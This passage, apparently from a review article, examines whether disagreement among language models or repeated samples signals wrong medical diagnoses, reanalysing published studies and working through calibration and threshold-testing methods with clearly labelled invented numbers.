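*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the hospital records of 660 patients, using two open models that are now old. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, a disturbed heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The token probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient, and their mean AUROC was 0.499, which is chance. Asking the models to state a percentage did no better, with an AUROC of 0.509. A conventional statistical program trained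 on the same records outperformed both methods.

The journal version, *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), reports the same results and notes that performance fell for the less common conditions. A nearly constant answer would produce this pattern in calibration. An answer of 33% is 10 points from the true rate of sepsis but 22 points from the rate of heart failure, so the model looks better calibrated for sepsis, the more common disease, even if its answers carry no information about either.

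Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found token probabilities promising for predicting whether a model's exam answer was right, which is a different task from estimating how likely a patient is to have a disease. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, returned to real patient data but put solved cases in the prompt. With as few as ten solved cases, token probabilities from GPT-4o and an open Llama model reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94 on three tasks, such as predicting death from sepsis. The raw probabilities ranked patients well but were very poorly calibrated because they clustered near 0 and 1.

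*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these quantities in the same 216 patients, who had bleeding around the brain. A more recent model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, used their records to estimate the probability of a dangerous later complication, loss of blood supply to the brain, and separately stated its confidence in that estimate.

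- **Disease probability:** The estimates were roughly calibrated, with a slight tendency to run too high as more days of data came in. Their AUROC was between 0.703 and 0.747, similar to that of two intensive care specialists.
- **Self-reported confidence:** This averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of at least 75% were wrong.
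- **Agreement between runs:** On 20 of the patients, repeated estimates differed by only 3.9 percentage points on average.

The repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, but the predictions were only moderately accurate. Although the study covers one hospital and one complication rather than open diagnosis, it used real patients and a far newer model than those Gao and colleagues tested.

### Turning a score into a probability

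A clinic can convert agreement into a probability if it has enough past cases with known diagnoses. The simplest method is binning, in which the clinic runs the panel on those cases, groups them by first-place share, and counts how often the leading diagnosis was right in each group. The following table uses invented results for 400 cases and a panel of five models.

| Models sharing the first choice | Cases | Leading diagnosis right | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | After logistic scaling |
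|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 180 | 162 | 90% | 85–94% | 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 90 | 63 | 70% | 60–78% | 74% |
| 3 of 5 | 70 | 35 | 50% | 39–61% | 53% |
| 2 of 5 | 45 | 15 | 33% | 21–48% | 30% |
| 1 of 5 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 7–45% | 14% |

When four models agree on the next patient's diagnosis, the clinic can report that diagnoses with this level of agreement have been right about 70% of the time. The bottom row has only 15 cases, so its interval is very wide.

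Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, deals with small groups by fitting one smooth curve to all the cases:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *c* × share))

The program fits *b* and *c* to the known results. Here they are −2.73 and 4.73, and the last column is calculated from them. The curve is stable because only two numbers have to be estimated, but it will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape.

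Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The accuracies in the table already rise with agreement, so isotonic regression would leave them unchanged. If the single-vote group had been right in 6 of 15 cases (40%), it would have been more accurate than the two-vote group (33%). Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and assign both a probability of 35% (21 of 60).

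Flexible calibration methods can fit chance patterns in a small sample. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns of this for both binning and isotonic regression. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared methods on 15 datasets, using a conventional prediction program rather than a language model. Confidence was high enough to be risky on 6 datasets before adjustment, on 11 after isotonic regression and on 3 after logistic scaling.

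Logistic scaling is not always safer. Bigan and Dufour found that, with 10 to 50 solved cases, it squeezed nearly all the probabilities into a narrow range, and on two of their three datasets it made the predictions less useful for decisions than no adjustment. They got the best overall results from beta calibration, which *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes as a more flexible formula of the same general kind. The choice matters less for a panel of five than for a finely graded score, because the panel has only five possible shares. Plain binning is easy to explain, and logistic scaling can steady the estimates for groups with few cases.

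The number of solved cases need not be large. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements with 50 examples. *Pinocchio* (2026) used about 100 examples from each new subject area and cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 with logistic scaling. Diagnosis may need more, especially if the clinic wants separate figures for common and rare diseases.

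These methods change the numbers without improving the ranking. Logistic scaling with a positive *c* keeps every case in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, and a flag on the lowest-scoring tenth of cases would pick out the same patients. Isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties. If the panel agrees as often on wrong diagnoses as on right ones, the methods will map every agreement share to about the same probability.

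### When the models or the patients change

A conversion table describes one panel of models and one group of patients. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used logistic scaling to cut the calibration error of four untrained models by a factor of 5 to 11, but did not treat the result as ready for use, because the scaling required known answers from the same subject area. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that conversions carried over better to some question sets and models than to others.

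Madrid-García and colleagues found that a model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and overconfident on another, even within one medical specialty. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option directly, was almost perfectly calibrated on rheumatology exam questions. When it gave an answer a probability of at least 0.90, it was right 98.5% of the time. On diagnostic vignettes from the same specialty, its mean probability was 66% but its accuracy was 50%, and only 84.6% of its answers at or above 0.90 were right. A clinic that built its conversion table from exam questions would similarly overstate the probability that a diagnostic suggestion for a patient is right.

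A change in prevalence has an effect that the clinic can estimate. Suppose that in an emergency department 20% of patients with chest pain have a pulmonary embolism, and that when four of five models put it first they are right 70% of the time. A family doctor then uses the same panel for patients of whom only 2% have the disease (again invented numbers). If the models vote in the same way for patients with the disease, and in the same way for those without it, the odds change in proportion to the odds before the vote:

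new odds = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.19

Odds of 0.19 are a probability of 16%. Four of five models still agree, but the diagnosis is now probably wrong.

Replacing a model can also make the table inaccurate, even if the new model is better. In the calculations from Liu's formula, raising mean accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 raises the probability that a unanimous vote is correct from 91% to 98%, so the old table would be too pessimistic. If the new model shares more of its errors with the rest of the panel, the old table could be too optimistic. The clinic should rerun its solved cases whenever a model changes, and collect new ones when it starts to see a different kind of patient. Until then, it can report "4 of 5 models" but has no basis for a percentage.

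## How well disagreement has predicted wrong answers

Medical researchers have tested whether wrong diagnoses get less agreement than right ones, but the coverage is uneven. Most tests sample one model repeatedly instead of using a panel, and most use exam questions with a fixed set of answers instead of asking for an open diagnosis. Disagreement usually predicted errors better than chance, but the AUROCs range from 0.51 to about 0.86, and the highest come from the tests least like clinical work.

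### One model, eleven answers

*Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (Kotelanski, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeated-sampling test closest to real diagnosis. The researchers used 191 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which ends with an expert diagnosis. They asked GPT-4 to diagnose each case eleven times, at a setting that made its answers vary. One researcher grouped answers that meant much the same, such as heart block and heart inflammation caused by Lyme disease, and a physician edited the groups. The agreement score was the share of the eleven answers in the largest group.

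Unlike in the work on pooled physicians, knowing the right diagnosis could not have affected the agreement scores, because the researchers finished the grouping before anyone graded the answers.

GPT-4's most common diagnosis was right in 80 cases (42%). Agreement among its answers predicted whether that diagnosis was right with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the confidence GPT-4 stated when asked and 0.59 for the length of its reasoning. The diagnosis was right nearly 75% of the time when all eleven answers agreed, and never when only two or three agreed.

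Low agreement was therefore an excellent warning of a wrong diagnosis, but about one unanimous diagnosis in four was also wrong. Given that error rate, Kotelanski and colleagues go too far in concluding that physicians can trust answers with high or complete agreement. The journal's cases are unusually hard, so the models would probably make fewer such errors with ordinary patients.

GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the advantage over self-reported confidence may have disappeared. GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities reached almost the same AUROC (0.768) on published cases, although each case came with four options.

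### Exam questions and weaker models

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) was a much broader study with simpler questions. Testoni and Calixto gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties and collected ten answers to each. They calculated entropy over the chosen options and compared it with token probabilities and self-reported confidence. Entropy performed best overall, consistent with an earlier comparison on older models.

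The reliability of the scores varied by specialty and type of question, so a clinic cannot assume that a score tested on cardiology questions will work as well on neurology. The smallest of the ten models, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination, as measured by AUROC, but was among the worst calibrated.

It was also one of the least accurate models, answering 48% of the cardiology questions correctly, while the two models trained to reason step by step answered 83% and 85%. A likely explanation is that a weak model often guesses, and its guesses vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers shuffled the options before every answer, so a model that favoured the first option, for example, would have kept changing its choice. A stronger model guesses less, and more of its errors may be misconceptions that it repeats every time. If so, good results from weak models overstate how well the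 same method would work on strong ones.

### Why one method worked on some tasks and not on others

The clearest evidence comes from Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. They registered their plan in advance and tested seven open models, again with ten answers to each question. They measured how well the entropy of the ten answers predicted whether the model was right.

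| Dataset | Task | Scored answers | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy gained by answering only the more certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 1,559 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 1,040 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,990 | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients went next, such as home or a ward | 1,930 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

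The last column shows what the AUROCs mean in practice. On LongHealth, one half of the answers was 10.2 points above the overall accuracy, so the half that a flag would pick out was 10.2 points below it, or about 20 points less accurate than the rest. On the emergency records the gap was under 9 points, even though a doctor would have had to review half the patients.

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the contrast to how consistently the models repeated their errors. On LongHealth, a model agreed with itself 94% of the time when it was right and 77% when it was wrong. On the emergency records, the figures were 83% and 79%. Out of ten answers, the difference is about 1.7 on LongHealth and 0.4 on the emergency records, and the latter is too small to separate right answers from wrong ones.

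The wrong answers were about equally repeatable in both datasets (77% and 79%). More of the difference came from the right answers, which were much less stable on the emergency records. A flag can fail because a model repeats its mistakes, and *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes one possible cause, which is that the mistakes come from the training data. A flag can also fail because the model's answers vary almost as much when it is right. The second problem may be common in emergency care, where the decision to admit someone can depend on things missing from the notes, such as whether anyone is at home to help.

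The same experiment shows that agreement can be useful as a warning even when voting does little for accuracy. Taking the most common of the ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Prompts that told the models to deliberate or check their work were no more dependable, with 52 of 176 comparisons significantly better than a baseline and 54 significantly worse.

### When the right answer is missing from the options

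Self-consistency did much worse in a test that changed the answer options. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) added "None of the above" to the options for questions about medical images, or replaced the correct option with it. The study tested whether a model's uncertainty when it answered the original question correctly could predict that it would get the changed version wrong.

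For MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.58 in the first test and 0.53 in the second. Its AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.69 for Qwen2-VL-7B. The probability that each model assigned to its chosen option did better in all four comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.81, and it needed only one answer.

The second test removed the correct option, as when a differential diagnosis omits the patient's disease. MedGemma then missed about 88% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and self-consistency barely predicted which ones.

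*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason not to choose models for a panel by their self-consistency. It compared models on medical concepts where language models make known mistakes. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to these mistakes. Consistency here meant applying a concept in the same way across related prompts, not repeating an answer to the same prompt. Most of the variation was also between models, so the result doesn't show that a particular answer becomes less reliable when a model repeats it.

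### Thirty-four models on radiology questions

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report the largest medical test of a panel in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They gave 34 models 169 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions, many of which describe a published case and offer four possible answers. Accuracy ranged from 37% for a tiny model to 88% for a leading one.

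The most common answer was right on 153 questions and wrong on 16. When it was right, a median of 88% of the models had chosen it, compared with 56% when it was wrong. This gap is the best evidence so far that disagreement within a panel of models is a sign of error on medical questions.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.88 between the share of models that chose the most common answer and the share that were right. Much of this correlation is built in, because the two shares are the same number whenever the most common answer is correct. If 30 of 34 models choose the correct answer, for example, both shares are 30 of 34. The most common answer was correct on 153 of the 169 questions, or 91%. Even if the 16 wrong answers had been spread evenly over every level of agreement, so that agreement did not predict errors at all, the two shares would still match on 91% of the questions and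 the correlation would still be high.

A better measure is Cliff's delta, which Farajiamiri and colleagues also report. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right majority has more agreement than a wrong one, minus the chance that it has less. It converts directly to an AUROC:

AUROC = (1 + delta) / 2

For all 169 questions, delta was 0.82, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. However, that figure includes 65 five-option questions on which the four wrong majorities had a median share of 15%. This is puzzling because if all 34 models choose among five options, the most popular option must get at least seven votes, or 21%. The other 104 questions don't have this problem. Their delta of 0.71 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, based on only 12 wrong majorities.

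Disagreement would probably predict wrong answers less well in a clinic's panel of five models than it did among these 34. The 34 models vary widely in quality, so the share that agree partly reflects how many of the weaker ones can answer the question, and therefore how hard it is. Five strong models would agree on many more questions.

### What shared evidence does to agreement

Farajiamiri and colleagues then repeated the test with retrieval. For each question, a program searched Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and wrote a report on the question and its options. All 34 models received the same report before they answered.

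| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Median entropy | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Median share choosing the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Questions with a wrong majority | 16 | 20 |

The typical model improved, but the panel's majority answer got slightly worse. Most of the gain went to weak models such as Ministral-8B, which rose from 54% to 76%, while many of the strongest models barely changed. The gains mainly added votes to answers that already had a majority, so they could do little to correct the panel's errors.

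Agreement rose on 106 questions, and the majority was wrong on 11 of these. The majority was right on 90% of the questions where agreement rose, compared with 88% of all questions with the report, so a rise in agreement barely helped predict whether the answer was right. On the worst question, the share of models giving the right answer fell by 79 percentage points, or about 27 of the 34 models.

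Agreement still distinguished right majorities from wrong ones after retrieval was added. On the 104 four-option questions, delta rose to 0.77, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89, because right majorities gained agreement too. But the median share behind a wrong majority also rose, from 58% to 67%. A clinic that flagged every case with less than two thirds agreement would have caught most wrong majorities before retrieval was added and only about half afterwards. A clinic that adds retrieval therefore needs to rerun its solved cases, just as it would after replacing a model.

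The researchers suggest giving different models different evidence as a way to keep the benefit without synchronising the errors. They did not test it.

### Twenty-one right answers out of 21

Ekingen and Ucdal (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models*, gave 25 multiple-choice questions about aortic dissection to GPT-4V, Med-PaLM 2 and BioGPT, a panel of a size that a clinic might use. All three models agreed on 21 questions and, according to the paper's analysis of agreement, were right every time. On the other four, two models outvoted the third, and the majority was right on two.

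A perfect score on 21 questions is weaker evidence than it looks. If unanimous answers were wrong with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 21 questions would be (1 − *p*)²¹. The highest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

So the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%, or roughly one unanimous answer in eight.

The paper also contradicts itself. According to its error analysis, all three models chose the same wrong treatment for a patient with both a dissection and a stroke. If so, the panel was right on 20 of its 21 unanimous answers and three of its four split ones. The upper limit on the error rate for unanimous answers would then be about 21%, and the AUROC would fall from 0.96 to 0.68. The accuracies reported for the individual models imply nine wrong answers in total, which is more than either account allows.

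Only eight of the 25 questions were about diagnosis, and the panel answered all eight correctly. The study therefore could not test whether disagreement predicts diagnostic errors, and at most it supports using agreement on treatment questions.

Newer models make this problem worse because they get so few exam questions wrong. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1 missed five of 233 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 missed eight and Gemini 3 Pro missed nine. Researchers cannot measure how well a flag catches errors when there are only five, so they need harder cases or many more cases.

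### A flag that did not work on chest X-rays

Siam, Faruk and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a low-confidence flag and tested it on 234 chest X-rays from patients. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each labeled every X-ray 1 for a possible abnormality or 0 for none. If their outputs did not match closely enough, the program flagged the case for manual review.

The models agreed on 170 X-rays and were right on 132 of them (77.6%). The researchers present this as an improvement on the individual models, but Claude alone was right on 76.9% of all 234. Subtracting the agreed cases from Claude's total shows how little the flag achieved:

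| | Claude right | Claude wrong | Claude's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree (170) | 132 | 38 | 78% |
| Models disagree (64) | 48 | 16 | 75% |

The flag sent 64 of the X-rays (27%) for review, and Claude was almost as accurate on those as on the rest. The AUROC was 0.51, which is practically chance. Review would have caught 16 of Claude's 54 errors, about as many as reviewing 64 X-rays chosen at random would have.

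GPT-4's weakness is a likely reason. It was right on only 63% of the X-rays, and when the two models disagreed, GPT-4 was usually wrong, so disagreement was more a sign of its poor performance than of anything about the X-ray. Neither model was good at this task. According to the reference labels, 196 of the 234 X-rays showed no abnormality, so a program that always answered 0 would have been right 84% of the time. The result is a reason to be careful about adding a poor model to a panel, but it doesn't show that disagreement between two good models would be equally useless.

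In a second test on 50 X-rays with written notes, accuracy was 91.3% when the models agreed. But the researchers had generated those notes from the correct labels, so the models could read the answers in the text.

### Real reports and clinicians' judgments

Two other panels of models also agreed on wrong answers, although neither panel made diagnoses. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), two small models extracted facts from real reports on children's tissue samples. They gave the same wrong value in 504 instances (14.0% of the total) and different wrong values in another 295. When both models were wrong, they therefore matched 63% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. Some of the facts were simple, such as whether a certain tissue was present, and had few possible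 wrong values, which made matching errors more likely.

In the same project, the models disagreed on the final diagnosis in 96.8% of reports, so flagging every disagreement would have marked nearly every report. The researchers attribute the high rate partly to limits in the program that compared the models' wording.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as a panel judging whether medical answers were appropriate when important information was missing. The four models unanimously approved 31 answers. One clinician agreed with 84% of these approvals, and a stricter clinician agreed with 74%.

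Requiring a unanimous verdict from four leading models from different companies matched the stricter clinician about as well as Grok did alone, with scores of 0.56 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grok alone matched the other clinician better (0.45 against 0.38). Using all four models was therefore no clear improvement on using the best one, though a clinic would not know in advance which one was best.

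### Open diagnoses

No study here directly reports how well disagreement predicts wrong answers when several models name their own diagnoses, but one gives enough figures to put limits on it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested Doctorina, a clinical AI system, and four general language models on 150 primary care cases. The first-choice diagnoses of all five were right in 70 cases and wrong in eight. Doctorina's was wrong in 27.

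Suppose that a clinic shows doctors Doctorina's diagnosis and flags any case where the five systems don't all agree. The 70 cases that every system got right get no flag. The eight that every system got wrong escape the flag only if all five named the same wrong diagnosis, which the totals don't show. Every other case gets a flag, because at least one system was right and at least one was wrong. The results must therefore lie between two extremes:

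| | All eight shared failures get a flag | None of them gets a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases left unflagged (coverage) | 70 of 150 (47%) | 78 of 150 (52%) |
| Errors among them (selective risk) | 0 of 70 (0%) | 8 of 78 (10%) |
| Doctorina's errors caught | 27 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Even in the worse case, the error rate among unflagged cases is well below Doctorina's overall rate of 18%. This is encouraging, and it comes from open diagnosis with a panel of realistic size. However, the rule flags about half of all patients, most of whom have a correct diagnosis. A looser rule would flag fewer of them, but its results would depend on how the votes split in each case.

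Physicians also worked through these cases, and in seven of the eight that all the systems got wrong, every physician response was wrong too. A second opinion might not have corrected the errors that a flag based on disagreement was most likely to miss.

The same reasoning gives a rougher limit for real patients. *A Super-Learner with Large Language Models for Medical Emergency Advising* (Aityan, Mosaddegh and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, each from a different company, on the records of 420 real emergency cases. Emergency physicians counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the confirmed diagnosis. Individual models were right in 58% to 65% of cases. A weighted vote was right in 70% according to the paper's table of results, or 67% according to its text. At least one model was right in 85% of cases.

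If the vote was right in 70% of cases, it was wrong in 126. In half of these, at least one model had the right diagnosis, so the models must have disagreed. Flagging every disagreement would therefore have caught at least half of the errors. In the other 63 cases, all five models were wrong, and the flag would have caught the error only if their wrong answers differed. The number of false alarms can't be calculated from these totals, because they don't include how often all the models agreed on the right answer.

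*Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) is even closer to what a clinic would want. Four models wrote their own diagnoses for 184 consecutive patients in an emergency intensive care unit, once with the data from the first 24 hours and once with the complete record, after the researchers had removed the stated diagnoses. With the complete record, the first diagnosis was right in 51.6% to 64.1% of cases. That leaves many errors that a warning based on disagreement could catch, but the study was designed to compare accuracy, and none of its stated end points concerned agreement between the models.

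### The results side by side

| Answers from | Format | Study | Size | How well agreement marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model repeatedly | Open diagnosis | Kotelanski and colleagues | GPT-4, 191 cases | AUROC 0.77 |
| One model repeatedly | Multiple choice | Testoni and Calixto | 10 models, 1,810 questions | Best method overall; varied by specialty |
| One model repeatedly | Set answers and short text | Eryılmaz and colleagues | 7 models, 4 datasets | AUROC 0.56 to 0.73 |
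| One model repeatedly | Multiple choice on images | *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* | MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B | AUROC 0.53 to 0.77 for answers that turned wrong |
| Panel | Multiple choice | Farajiamiri and colleagues | 34 models, 169 questions | AUROC about 0.86 on 104 of them |
| Panel | Multiple choice | Ekingen and Ucdal | 3 models, 25 questions | Unanimous: 21 of 21 right; split: 2 of 4 |
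| Panel | Yes or no on X-rays | Siam and colleagues | 2 models, 234 X-rays | AUROC 0.51 |
| Panel | Open diagnosis | *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* | 5 systems, 150 cases | AUROC between 0.64 and 0.78 |

The AUROCs for Farajiamiri and colleagues, Siam and colleagues and the 150 primary care cases are calculated here from the published figures.

The table does not allow a fair comparison of repeated sampling with panels, because the panels answered different questions from the single models and the studies score different things, such as one model's answer in some and the majority's in others. None of these medical studies runs both methods on the same cases. Hamidieh and colleagues did so outside medicine, and the mixed panel usually performed better.

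### What remains untested

None of these studies measured whether the cases several models disagree on are the ones they get wrong when the models work from real patient records and name their own diagnoses. The 150 primary care cases can only put limits on that relationship, and Aityan and colleagues' emergency cases provide only half of the comparison needed to measure it.

Agreement across whole lists of diagnoses has been studied even less. All the results above concern a single answer per model, usually the first choice. They don't show whether a candidate that one model out of five ranks third is less likely to be correct than one that four models rank third, although a candidate flag assumes this. There is also no test of whether agreement works as well for rare diseases as for common ones, or as well on the first day in hospital as at discharge.

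Much of this needs no new patients. The intensive care study already has four models' diagnoses for each of its 184 patients at two points in their stay, along with the diagnosis that senior specialists agreed on. The only remaining step is to compare the models' answers with each other. GPT-5.1 misdiagnosed 75 of those patients when given the complete record. With that many errors, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.07, which is wide but still narrow enough to tell a useful flag from a worthless one.

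## Choosing a threshold and testing the flag on local cases

Published results cannot tell a clinic how many errors its own flag would miss, because that depends on its models, its patients and its matching rules. The clinic can measure it in six steps:

1. Collect consecutive cases whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed.
2. Fix the models, the prompt and the matching rules before running any of the cases.
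3. Have clinicians mark each leading diagnosis right or wrong without seeing how many models agreed.
4. For every possible threshold, plot the error rate among unflagged cases against coverage.
5. Choose a threshold.
6. Apply it, unchanged, to fresh cases.

### Collecting and marking the cases

A hand-picked set of cases gives the wrong error rate. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* used 300 hospital cases, 161 of them selected because the models disagreed with the ward's diagnosis. All ten models scored lower on these 161 than on the rest. A threshold based on such cases would probably be too strict for ordinary patients.

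The clinic also has to confirm the diagnosis in unflagged cases, because following up only the flagged ones would never reveal the errors that the flag missed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, identifies incomplete follow-up as their main weakness, since only seven checked a cancer registry for patients who screened negative.

The rules should also cover missing answers. The two Claude models in the hospital study returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images. If one of five models gives no answer and three agree, the clinic could count the agreement as 3 of 4 or 3 of 5, and it should decide which before seeing any results.

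Specialists can mark the same answer differently. In the same study, a second group of specialists rescored 30 of the models' answers against the reference diagnoses, and their scores for diagnosis had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the first group's. A clinician who knows that all five models said "pneumonia" may also accept it as close enough to a confirmed lung abscess, which would make agreement look more reliable than it is.

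### Error and coverage in 1,000 cases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic runs five models on 1,000 past cases and the leading diagnosis is wrong in 200. It flags every case in which fewer than four models share a first choice. The flag catches 60% of the wrong diagnoses and spares 75% of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 600 | 680 |

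Coverage is 68%. The error rate is 37.5% among flagged cases and 11.8% (80 of 680) among the others, compared with 20% overall. The flag is useful, but it misses 80 errors, and most of the cases flagged for review have a correct diagnosis.

A panel of five allows only a few other thresholds:

| Models that must agree to avoid a flag | Unflagged cases | Errors among them | Error rate | Errors caught |
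|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 450 | 36 | 8.0% | 164 |
| At least four | 680 | 80 | 11.8% | 120 |
| At least three | 860 | 134 | 15.6% | 66 |
| At least two | 970 | 182 | 18.8% | 18 |
| No flag | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 0 |

Even the strictest threshold leaves an error rate of 8%. No threshold can lower it further, because the remaining errors are cases in which all five models agree on a wrong diagnosis.

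Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the confirmed diagnosis. In the hospital study, senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the first expert panel. Nine of the ten models scored higher than that panel when judged against the senior specialists' diagnoses. The lead was statistically clear for only two models, and seeing the models' answers may have influenced the senior specialists. Still, if all the models agree on a diagnosis that contradicts the recorded one, that is a good reason to check the record.

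If such a check showed that the models were right in 20 of the 80 cases counted as missed errors, the error rate among unflagged cases would fall from 11.8% to 8.8%. But rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the measured error rate, not raise it. The clinic should also recheck a random sample of the cases it marked right, with reviewers who don't know how each case was first marked.

### How costs move the threshold

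The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than an extra review. If one review counts as 1 unit of cost and reviewers correct every error they see, the total is

cost = flagged cases + missed errors × cost of one missed error

For the invented cases, this gives:

| Models that must agree to avoid a flag | Missed error costs 4 | Missed error costs 10 | Missed error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
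| Review every case | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| All five | 694 | **910** | 1,270 |
| At least four | **640** | 1,120 | 1,920 |
| At least three | 676 | 1,480 | 2,820 |
| At least two | 758 | 1,850 | 3,670 |
| No flag | 800 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. Requiring all five models to agree, instead of four, adds 230 cases to the review pile, 44 of them wrong. That is one error for every 5.2 extra reviews, so the stricter rule is better if missing an error is worse than doing 5.2 reviews. Unanimous cases contain one error for every 12.5 reviews. If missing an error is worse than doing 12.5 reviews, the clinic should review every case, and the flag is useful only for deciding which to review first or most thoroughly.

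These figures overstate the benefit of review, because the reviewing doctors also miss some errors. If they corrected only half of the errors, each break-even point would double.

The consequences of an error also vary by diagnosis. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* gave high priority to disagreements about important items, such as the final diagnosis, and low priority to disagreements about one minor count. A clinic could similarly use a stricter threshold for chest pain than for a rash, but each extra threshold needs enough cases of its own.

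### Testing a threshold with Learn then Test

Suppose the clinic will accept an error rate of at most 12% among unflagged cases. Requiring four votes gave 11.8%, which appears to pass, but the rate could easily be 13% in another 1,000 patients. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a threshold set on exam questions with a simple method had a target error rate of 10% but produced 15.7% on new questions.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that allows for chance. The clinic lists its candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, it starts from the assumption that the true error rate among unflagged cases is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the results would then be very unlikely. If *n* cases are unflagged and *E* of them are wrong, the test calculates

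*p* = probability of *E* or fewer errors in *n* cases if the true error rate equals the limit

This is a binomial probability, like the chance of at most 80 heads in 680 tosses of a biased coin. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the simplest version of the method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a mistake by the number of candidate thresholds. With four candidates and a total risk of 5%, each threshold must have a *p* of at most 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125.

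Take a limit of 15% and the rule that at least four models must agree. If the true error rate were 15%, the clinic would expect 102 errors in 680 cases. It found 80. The chance of 80 or fewer is about 0.009, so the threshold passes. The results for all four candidates are:

| Models that must agree to avoid a flag | *p* for a 15% limit | *p* for a 12% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All five | below 0.0001 | 0.004 |
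| At least four | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| At least three | 0.70 | above 0.99 |
| At least two | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With a 15% limit, the clinic can require four votes and leave 68% of cases unflagged. With a 12% limit, it must require a unanimous vote, which leaves 45% unflagged. With a 10% limit, no threshold passes and the clinic would have to review every case, even though the unanimous cases had an observed error rate of 8%.

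Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less conservative correction. The clinic tests the strictest threshold first, then the next, and stops at the first failure, which lets each test use the full 0.05. With a limit of 14.5%, *p* for the four-vote rule is about 0.022, which passes under this method but not under Bonferroni.

The number of cases matters as much as the error rate. With 250 cases and the same percentages, the four-vote rule would leave 170 cases unflagged, 20 of them errors. The *p* for a 15% limit would be 0.14, so the threshold would fail.

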